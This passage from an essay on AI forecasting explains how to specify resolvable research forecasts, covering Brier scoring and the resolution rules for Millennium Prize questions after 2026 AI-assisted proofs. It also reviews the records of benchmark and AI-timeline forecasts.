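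Anthropic could make the comparison far more reliable by publishing Claude's unaided success rate on randomly chosen internal tasks of each length. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' tasks already come close to this. Anthropic's figures would replace the conversion factor with a measurement, though outsiders would still have to trust how the company chose the tasks and judged success.

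## Writing a research forecast so that it can be judged

Ryan Greenblatt had to supply the criteria for Anthropic's forecast himself, and another reader could reasonably have chosen different ones. Forecasters can avoid this problem by settling nine things in advance:

- The event. A mathematical problem might count as solved when someone posts a proof, when software accepts it, or when an institution awards a prize. For the Riemann hypothesis, the first two came a day apart and the third may take years.
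- The field. A theorem could fulfil a forecast about "science" but not one about biology.
- The AI system's share of the work. It might supply the central idea, write the whole argument or help with one part.
- The human help and money allowed. OpenAI's staff moved agents between problems during the Navier–Stokes run, which cost millions of dollars. A forecast that AI would solve such a problem unaided for $2,000 would still be open.
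- The quality threshold. Some results that pass peer review fail when another laboratory repeats the work.
- The date. A discovery and its confirmation usually need separate deadlines.
- The judge. This can be a person, an institution or a panel, with a substitute in case the first choice declines.
- The doubtful cases. The rules should say what happens if two teams dispute the credit or if someone withdraws the result.
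- The probability. Without one, nobody can score the forecaster.

### Why the probability has to be a number

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he learned that a State Department reader had understood the odds to be much lower, he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

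Readers can misinterpret probability words even when the words are defined. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very likely" officially means a probability above 90%. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers took such phrases to mean less extreme probabilities than the official definitions, even with the definitions in front of them. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

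Anthropic's "we expect" has the same problem. By contrast, the mathematician James Maynard said he was 98 or 99% certain that the Riemann proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

The usual way to score such numbers is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For one forecast it is:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who says 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts, and anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%.

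The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the true chance is q but states p, the score they should expect is:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the second part depends on the probability they state, and it is smallest when p equals q. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 40% expects a score of 0.24 if they state 40% and 0.28 if they state 20% or 60%. A single score shows very little about whether a forecast was well judged, because even a well-judged 20% forecast scores badly one time in five.

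### The Millennium question

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from 339 experts on AI and related policy and from 60 superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In one question, the institute asked for the probability that AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040.

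In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the survey, explained to Reynolds the reasons for his answers. He began with the wording, which counts AI as having substantially assisted if five mathematicians who specialise in the problem's field would agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Mayland thought this definition helped, but still allowed for people who might interpret it more generously.

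The last condition is the hardest to judge, because the experts must decide what people would have achieved without AI. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were close behind OpenAI on Navier–Stokes, but they had also relied heavily on AI, so their progress is weak evidence that people would soon have reached the result without it.

"Solved" in this question means that the Clay Mathematics Institute has accepted the solution. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute will consider a solution only if a suitable outlet published it at least two years ago and mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

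Mayland put the chance for 2027 at 2%, almost entirely because of the two-year rule. Someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, and Clay would have had to approve it as soon as the two years were up.

He had less evidence for the later dates. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture, and he estimated that the problems had been around for about 100 years on average. He also wasn't sure how relevant AI's scores on mathematical benchmarks were, since a Millennium problem requires deep thought over a very long time. But he tried not to assume that what is hard for people must be hard for AI.

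The biggest influence on his forecast was a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Early in 2025, Hassabis had said that the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland therefore had to decide how far to trust a chief executive's claim about his own company. He settled on 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. (A year and a half from then was the middle of 2026, so Hassabis was only a couple of months early, although it was OpenAI that announced a solution.)

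The median forecasts for 2030 were much lower, at 20.4% for the experts and 20.5% for the superforecasters. Mayland suggested that others might have given more weight to Clay's rules or not seen Hassabis's statement. For 2040, the median expert gave 60%, but a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Some of that disagreement may come from experts interpreting the question differently. Mayland warned that if a question is poorly defined, 100 forecasters may in effect be answering 100 different questions.

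If Clay accepts an AI-assisted solution by the end of 2030, Mayland will score 0.36 on that forecast and the median expert 0.63. If it doesn't, he will score 0.16 and the median expert 0.04.

Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 will almost certainly score 0.0004, which is close to perfect. He answered the question correctly, but the score won't measure how well he predicted AI's mathematical ability. AI systems had done much of the work on two Millennium problems more than a year before the deadline, and someone who had foreseen the 2026 proofs and read the rules would also have given 2%.

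### How Clay decides

For the 2030 question, the two-year rule means that a journal must publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028. According to International Business Times, no journal had published a complete, human-readable account of the Riemann proof as of December 2026. If one did so at the end of 2027, Clay could begin considering it at the end of 2029. Clay announced that the solution to the Poincaré conjecture had met its conditions seven years after publication. The same delay would put a decision on the Riemann proof in 2034.

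The Clay Mathematics Institute has a great deal of discretion under its full rules, *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022). A solution should normally appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, but Clay can relax the requirements if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is probably correct. To judge whether mathematicians accept a solution, it can look at related books, articles, conferences and awards. If it then decides the solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the field.

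The institute does not explain its decisions and normally keeps its deliberations confidential for 50 years, so forecasters will have little warning of what it will decide.

Attribution could be as much of an obstacle to winning the prize as correctness. Clay pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights someone else published earlier, and it may give that person a share of the prize. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster insists the key ideas behind the Navier–Stokes results came from Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. Clay may award nothing, even for a correct proof, if it cannot settle who deserves credit.

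The Clay institute's prize rules date from 2018 and do not mention AI. Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* notes that only people, not Claude, can receive the money, and that the rules give no guidance on how to weigh Claude's contribution against Alpöge's. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

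Bridson's hesitation is about the prize, not AI's ability. He called the Riemann announcement historic. SBS's *AI가 수학 난제 '리만 가설' 풀었다면…상금 14억 원은 누가 받을까* reports that he said in the same BBC interview that, in pure intellectual ability, there was effectively nothing only humans could do.

Clay can also change its rules at any time, so a forecaster has to consider whether it will do so before the deadline. When Mayland forecast the spread of driverless taxis, the question relied on an engineering body's definition of a high level of driving automation, so he checked how often the body had changed its definitions. The risk is greater for the Millennium question, because Clay's president has said publicly that the current rules did not anticipate a case like this one.

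### The same proofs under different wordings

Other forecasting questions about the Millennium problems have very different rules for AI's share of the work. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires a proof or disproof in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal, but not Clay's approval. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030.

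"Operating independently" is hard to apply to the 2026 proofs. According to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), OpenAI's paper on Navier–Stokes lists the company as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. A Quanta Magazine article credited AI in its headline and "Mathematicians at OpenAI" in its summary. AI worked less independently on the Riemann proof, because Alpöge chose the approach.

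Manifold, a site where people bet on predictions with play money, has several versions of the question. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* lets people design and prompt the system but not add new mathematical insights. Either a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that Clay has officially accepted can establish that the AI met this standard, but the second is impossible because Clay does not take submissions. *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* is less strict about human ideas but requires that the AI be credited as the principal solver.

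Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* shows a fourth wording, a betting contract that pays out if Clay awards a prize, whether a person or an AI finds the solution. The solution must be "a positive proof as originally stated", and a disproof does not count. Clay itself accepts an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem in either direction. OpenAI proved that flows can break down, which is one of the four statements in Clay's official description but the opposite of what the problem's full name, "existence and smoothness", suggests. Traders could therefore dispute whether OpenAI's result counts as a positive proof.

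The table gives the most plausible ruling under each wording, assuming both proofs are correct. The last row is a simpler question, added for comparison.

| What the question requires | Early December 2026 | Navier–Stokes by 2030 | Riemann by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI substantially assists and Clay accepts the solution | Neither counts | Possible, but experts may dispute how original the AI's part was | Possible, if a journal publishes the proof by the end of 2028 |
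| Metaculus: AI works independently and a journal publishes the proof | Neither counts | Depends on whether steering by OpenAI's staff is allowed | Unlikely, because Alpöge chose the approach |
| Manifold, before 2030: AI supplies every mathematical insight | Neither counts | Possible | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Manifold, before 2032: AI is the principal solver | Neither counts | Likely once a journal publishes the proof and mathematicians accept it | Depends on whether Alpöge or Claude gets the main credit |
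| Solflare: Clay awards a prize for a positive proof | Neither counts | Doubtful, because the proof shows a breakdown | Possible before 2030 only if a journal publishes the proof by the end of 2027 |
| AI substantially assists with a proof that experts or software have verified | Riemann counts, Navier–Stokes probably does | Probably yes | Yes |

From the last question, a forecaster would have learned in 2026 whether AI could do this kind of mathematics. The other five may take years to settle, and their answers may conflict. But the last question would be easy to answer incorrectly in a less clear-cut case. Peer review and waiting periods exist because many announced proofs of famous problems have turned out to be false.

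Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* handles the problem of credit better because it has separate answers for a human proof, an AI proof, a collaboration and no proof. In February 2026 traders gave a collaboration 20%, an AI working without people 3% and no proof 75%. But a proof counts only if a prestigious journal publishes it in time, so the market could resolve to "no proof" even if software had accepted a proof years earlier.

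Order can matter as well. isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, asked only about the next problem to fall, and forecasters put the chance at 38% in November 2025. The answer could depend on whether the Navier–Stokes or the Riemann proof counts as the next solution. It could even go to a person, because the Italian mathematician Alessandro Masullo released his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis, without AI, on the same day as Alpöge. (Nobody appears to have confirmed it.)

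Actual rulings offer little guidance so far. Manifold settled one question with a deadline of June 2025 as a "no", which was easy because nobody had announced a credible AI proof by then. That question's list of unsolved Millennium problems mistakenly left out P versus NP and included "the Diophantine Equation", which is not one of them. The meaning of "AI system" may also need a ruling. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* refers to "a single AI system", and 10,000 cooperating agents might or might not count as one.

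A result can also satisfy the rules without being what people had in mind. Scientific American concluded that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem as Clay wrote it, but not as many experts imagine it. The proof needs an outside force, which some mathematicians may regard as a loophole. A forecaster who predicted that AI would not settle whether a fluid can blow up on its own could have been right about OpenAI's result and still lost if the forecast was judged by Clay's wording.

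### Judgement by a panel

When no rule can capture an idea such as "important", a panel can decide instead. The voting rule then needs as much care as the question's wording. Suppose that five experts judge a result and each independently has an 80% chance of approving it. The chance that all five approve is 33%, while the chance that at least three do is 94%, so two questions that differ only in their voting rule could have opposite answers. Experts who read the same reviews are not fully independent, which would bring the two figures closer together.

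The Forecasting Research Institute asked a much larger panel about the general pace of AI progress. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would, among other things, compress years of research into days or weeks. The experts had to predict what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario was the closest match to reality.

Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But the experts had predicted the scenario's share of votes, which can be very different from its probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, while another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, even though they disagree about how likely most of the panel is to choose it.

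A reader pointed out the problem in November 2025. The pseudonymous writer titotal, who often checks AI forecasts, helped establish that it was an error and published a full explanation. The institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The correction matters because people had been quoting the figure as the probability of extremely fast progress, which nobody can calculate from the answers.

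A second weakness of asking people to predict a panel's vote is that the panel's standards may change. By 2030, its members may take for granted things that would have astonished them in 2025, so they could vote "moderate" even if progress had been rapid by the forecasters' standards. Keeping the original descriptions and having the panel judge each part separately would reduce this drift.

### Bets

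Two people who bet on a forecast have to agree on the terms first. In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, drew up a list of ten tasks for their bet. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, as decided by a panel of judges. The loser gives money to a charity the winner chooses.

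Some of the tasks are fairly easy to test, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases or converting mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Others are defined by comparison with prizes, such as making "Nobel-caliber" scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement, or writing books and screenplays good enough for a Pulitzer or an Oscar.

Brundage wins if AI completes at least eight of the tasks, so he could win without any Nobel-caliber discovery or lose even if AI made several. Readers will therefore learn little about scientific discovery from the outcome unless the judges publish a decision on every task. The judges will also have to decide what "Nobel-caliber" means without waiting for the Nobel committees.

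A bet shows only roughly what the bettor believes. Someone who risks $100 to win $300 breaks even if their chance of winning is 25%, so accepting the bet suggests they think their chance is at least that high, though their estimate could be 26% or 90%. They might also accept a bad bet for the attention a public challenge attracts, especially when the money is small.

### Clark's prediction as three questions

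Jack Clark predicted an AI-assisted discovery that would later win a Nobel Prize. This combines claims about what AI contributes, how important the result is, and whether it will win the prize. Each can be a separate question.

All three questions can share some rules. The discovery must be in physics, chemistry, or physiology or medicine, and the team must make it public between 20 May 2026, the date of Clark's lecture, and 30 April 2027. People may give any amount of help and spend any amount of money, but the team must publish the cost and a record of what the AI system did. At least four of five specialists must agree that the team probably could not have made the discovery by then without AI. A forecasting organisation chooses the specialists before anyone nominates a discovery, and none of them may work for the team or for the AI's developer.

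| | Contribution | Importance | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Will a team make a discovery with essential help from AI? | Will specialists consider such a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize? | Will such a discovery win a Nobel Prize? |
| Threshold | An independent laboratory confirms the main result | At least six of nine specialists rank it above half of the field's prize-winning discoveries of the past 20 years | The official citation names the discovery |
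| Judge | The five specialists | Nine other specialists in the field, chosen in the same way | The Nobel Foundation's announcement, plus the five specialists on AI's role |
| Deadline | 30 April 2029 | 30 April 2030 | 31 December 2047 |
| Doubtful cases | "No" if the record of the AI's work is missing or credit is still in dispute | "No" if the contribution question resolved "no" | "Yes" if the prize also covers other work; substitutes replace specialists who are no longer available |

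Clark gave no probability for his prediction, so anyone answering these questions must supply one for each. The three probabilities must also be consistent. The importance question can't be more likely to resolve yes than the contribution question, because a yes to the first requires a yes to the second. Someone who gives the importance question 20%, and expects half of the discoveries that pass it to win by 2047, should give the award question about 10%, plus a little for discoveries that the specialists underrate.

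The contribution question can be answered soonest, but it leaves out the importance of the discovery, which was the most striking part of Clark's claim. A modest finding about an obscure protein could qualify if AI was essential to it and another laboratory confirmed it. The question is also stricter than Clark's claim in requiring that AI be essential. Clark said only that humans and an AI system would make the discovery together, which could be true even if the AI's contribution was useful but people could have managed without it.

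The importance question still involves a comparison with Nobel-winning work, but without the benefit of hindsight. Three years may be too short to recognise a discovery whose importance depends on later work by others. Specialists in the 1990s could easily have overlooked the algae research that led to this year's medicine prize. The experts voting on the question could also overrate a result that an AI company had promoted heavily. Those who disagree about what makes science important will disagree here too, and the six-vote threshold only determines whose view prevails.

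The award question is the closest to Clark's own words, but it is of little use to anyone making decisions now. Awards come about 20 years after the discovery on average, so even a deadline in 2047 might miss half of the 2027 discoveries that eventually win. The answer would also depend on the committees' tastes, competition from other discoveries and whether the discoverers were still alive. A "no" in 2047 would therefore be weak evidence that AI had failed to contribute to great science in 2027.

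Publishing forecasts on all three questions would make each of these losses matter less. For example, a "yes" on contribution in 2029 would not show that Clark had been right about a Nobel Prize. But people would be strongly tempted to claim that it did, because the contribution question would be answered 18 years before the one Clark raised.

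## How such forecasts have done and where they now disagree

Most of the evidence on forecasters' accuracy comes from benchmark questions, because these can usually be answered within about a year, while questions like the three about Jack Clark's prediction may take years.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test, the best AI system would solve. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

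The forecast was off by only about three problems, since the set had 15 and GPT-5.2 solved five when the forecast amounted to about two. The problems also change over time, and the institute warned that models may score lower on later sets. According to a comment below the article, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, which made three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two.

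Other results suggest that experts expect too little of AI. In a September 2025 paper, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. Only 23% of the experts on the institute's panel, and 6% of the public, expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but Epoch AI declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

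A group with higher expectations did better. In its yearly forecasting survey, the AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score before the forecast | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
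| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some forecasters may have had an advantage, because OpenAI's o3 had raised the FrontierMath record to 24% by the time the organisers updated the survey's reference figures. The clearest failure was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch thinks many respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would suggest dangerous hacking skills, so part of the error was in predicting what companies would publish rather than what models could do.

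Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about benchmark results than those who expected them later. Someone can foresee rapid gains on benchmarks and still doubt that those gains bring human-level machines much closer. We therefore can't use a forecaster's record on benchmarks to decide whose long-range forecast to trust.

The same people did worse on questions about AI's effects on the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

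Even people who measure AI professionally have had to revise their forecasts quickly. In January 2026 a METR employee predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. A few weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, up from five. A follow-up post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. But Benjamin Todd later estimated 30 to 40 hours, which is within the original range, so the January forecast may still prove more accurate than the revised one. METR's current tasks are too short to show which is closer.

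### A scenario graded by its authors

*AI 2027* made broader claims than any benchmark forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that overall progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

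The grade depends on the averaging method. Averages across categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while the mean of the individual predictions was 75% and their median 84%. By July 2026, new data had moved the authors' overall estimate to about 75%. The authors graded their own work, but they published the alternative averages, so readers can see how much the choice of method matters.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the change would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

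By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had changed their minds. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* estimated from METR's investigation at Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, which put this effect five months ahead of the scenario. This grade and the earlier one can both be right, because benchmark scores and other measures can lag behind the scenario while AI's contribution to its own development runs ahead of it.

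The November estimate also counted against the group's forecasting model. In August, even the version with Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, which produced the fastest progress, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The model may have been wrong, but METR's estimate may also be too high, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3 times. When a measurement this uncertain contradicts a model, a forecaster should trust both a little less. Lifland and colleagues instead assumed in much of their new analysis that METR was right.

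### Why the record on long research is thin

Few forecasts about whole research projects have resolved. Until recently, AI systems could not attempt such projects, so people had little reason to write precise questions about them. The projects are also slow to grade, and many forecasts have been too vague to judge. One of the few clear forecasts came from collaborators of Kirgis and colleagues, who gave each AI-written paper a 30% chance of acceptance. Two rejections are too few to show whether that estimate was accurate.

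Companies also tend to judge for themselves whether they have met their targets. OpenAI declared its automated research intern ready by the September 2026 deadline it had set about a year earlier, but it defined "research intern", chose the data and judged the result itself.

Mathematics provides most of the remaining record, and there forecasters were too cautious. thezvi's post on the Riemann proof includes the claim that a week earlier forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. The claim doesn't identify the forecasters. If it is accurate, their forecast was nine years too late. However, software could confirm the answer to this problem within a day. Most fields have no such check, so it would be a mistake to apply the same correction to every forecast about research.

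### From scores to research

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, uses benchmarks to forecast what AI could do in scientific research, one field at a time. Epoch first concludes that developers can keep increasing the computing power they use for training by four to five times a year until 2030, when the largest models would use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. It then extends the trends on benchmarks where AI is already improving and considers what a system that solved each benchmark could do in a scientist's job. Finally, it looks for parts of the job that would still be slow.

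Epoch expected AI to write complex scientific programs from plain descriptions by 2030. In mathematics, it expected AI to help turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and thought AI might prove substantial results on its own before 2030. In molecular biology, it expected AI to answer difficult questions about laboratory procedures. It also expected weather forecasts to improve, especially with more data.

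The effect on science was much harder to work out than the scores. Epoch estimated that assistants would make researchers at least 10% to 20% more productive at work outside the laboratory, based on trials with software engineers. It also expected desk research to advance proportionally more than physical work. Most of the drugs that regulators would approve by 2030 were already in development, so better ideas in 2026 would hardly change them.

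Epoch acknowledges that its method can't extend a trend that has not started. Its example of a task on which AI had shown little improvement was proving a new, substantial theorem without help. About a year later, AI systems were doing most of the work on such proofs. The method is therefore better at setting a minimum for what AI will be able to do than at predicting when it will gain the hardest abilities.

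In a pilot survey in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what would follow if AI reached certain levels. The main outcome they asked about was a threefold acceleration in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much computing power, and better algorithms halve the amount needed for a given performance, effective compute rises fourfold. The acceleration counted if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

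The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. They then imagined that AI already did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, narrowing the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. They would have learned little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many already expected that by 2027.

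This suggests that evidence from long projects could settle disagreements that short tests can't. But the experts' median hardly changed. The medians alone can't show whether the experts already expected AI to manage month-long projects or thought this ability would not speed up progress much. METR calls the results only suggestive, because the group was tiny and its members sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

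The AI Futures Project at first used time horizons to forecast when AI would reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 during that quarter. He had shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and had reduced the 80%-success horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

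The necessary horizon was still a guess. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred the speed-up that AI gives engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up, estimate how fast the remainder doubles, and extend that trend to the level they expect of an automated coder. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5, and three doublings would raise it to 4, which is a fivefold speed-up. This replaces a guess about test scores with a measure of actual work, but most of the data are employees' estimates of their own productivity.

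### The newest dated forecasts

After METR's report on Anthropic, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. thezvi agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance for 2027 below 50%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made the clearest revision since the November proofs, raising his probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

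Other forecasts predate the proofs. OpenAI set its target for an automated researcher in 2025 and repeated it in September 2026. That month, a paper by 22 researchers cited tentative extrapolations to projects lasting months. The Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed its panel about AGI in April and May.

| Source | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down |
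| Lifland and colleagues | AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| thezvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI | A system that advances deep learning and alignment research under human supervision | A goal for March 2028, with no probability |
| Paper by 22 researchers | AI can automate research projects that take months | Possibly by mid-2028 |
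| Shane Legg | AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI: AI surpasses a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel agrees that it exists | Median of 2050, assuming it happens before 2100 |

### Different events or real disagreement?

Some of these dates differ because they refer to different milestones. OpenAI's system would still work under human supervision, while a superhuman AI researcher would be worth more to a company than an entire human team. OpenAI's goal is therefore easier but has a later date, so the two schedules are further apart than they look. But a company may set a deadline it is confident of meeting rather than name the most likely date.

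The definition of a superhuman AI researcher compares AI working alone with people working without AI. A company whose AI meets this definition could still get better results by keeping some of its human researchers.

The word "timelines" causes similar confusion. Lifland has said he worries that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, but this is not his median date for AI reaching any particular ability. Legg's forecast is also hard to interpret, because Inc. Russia doesn't report how demanding his definition of AGI is.

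But different definitions can't explain the gap between 2027 and 2050. The AI Futures Project's second event is at least as demanding as the panel's AGI, because it requires AI to beat top experts and not just nine professionals in ten. Yet the group gives it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. The panel's median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%, and half of that implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

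The panel also required most of its members to agree that AGI existed, which could add a few years. It answered before METR's report and the autumn's proofs. Lifland moved his median by about three years after one report, so the panel might now give an earlier date too. But even if each effect accounted for five years, a gap of more than a decade would remain, and that has to come from disagreement about how AI will develop.

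### Will the trends last?

The best argument for expecting the trends to continue is that they have continued despite many predictions of a slowdown. Epoch found that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and that extending the trend in 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 fairly well. It also examined possible shortages of data, chips, electricity and money, and found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030.

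The best counterargument is that growth at this rate can't continue for long afterwards. Epoch estimated that the largest training runs used about 2.5% of the world's leading AI chips while they were running, and that those chips' total computing capacity grew 2.3-fold a year. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a single run would need all of the chips in about five to seven years, between 2030 and 2032. Training compute could then grow only as fast as manufacturers add capacity.

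This matters a great deal for a forecast of 2050 but hardly at all for one of 2027. If AI is only a few doublings from automating research, the trend has to last only another year or so, but if it is 20 doublings away, growth has to continue well after the easiest ways of increasing it have run out.

### How far does benchmark ability carry over?

Naam makes the strongest case that benchmark results don't carry over to real work. He estimates that AI has an 80% success rate on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He calculates that the forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

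Success also varies between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing software that serves models to users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They were still weak at planning experiments and judging research. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that staff said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people, though one researcher credited an agent with important ideas.

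The best reply is that a constant gap causes only a short delay when growth is exponential. Closing a 33-fold gap takes five doublings, and closing a 41-fold gap takes 5.4. At 131 days per doubling, either gap would close in less than two years. Whether the gap is widening, as Naam believes, matters more. His evidence comes from the 80% horizon at OpenAI between June and October, a short period. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. If they now delegate harder ones, the figures understate the agents' progress.

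Planned Obsolescence gives another reason to expect ability on shorter tasks to carry over to longer ones. Most year-long software projects consist of pieces that take a few weeks, and different people can do them. An agent that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might then be enough for projects of any size, with some agents managing others. The author doubts that this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months. The post also suggests that a mathematician's year-long struggle with one conjecture may be a single task. Research probably contains more work of this kind than software engineering does.

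### Does AI speed up its own development?

METR's investigation is the best evidence that the acceleration will continue. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop it, and that staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Lifland and colleagues showed that a superhuman AI researcher could arrive soon even if progress accelerated no further. Extending the recent rate in a straight line gave a date before the end of 2027, and their other methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. But most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of that data, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

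Sceptics can point out that the estimate depends heavily on METR's choices. Its main figure, a 1.9-fold increase in the growth of Anthropic's scores, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 in alternative analyses, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

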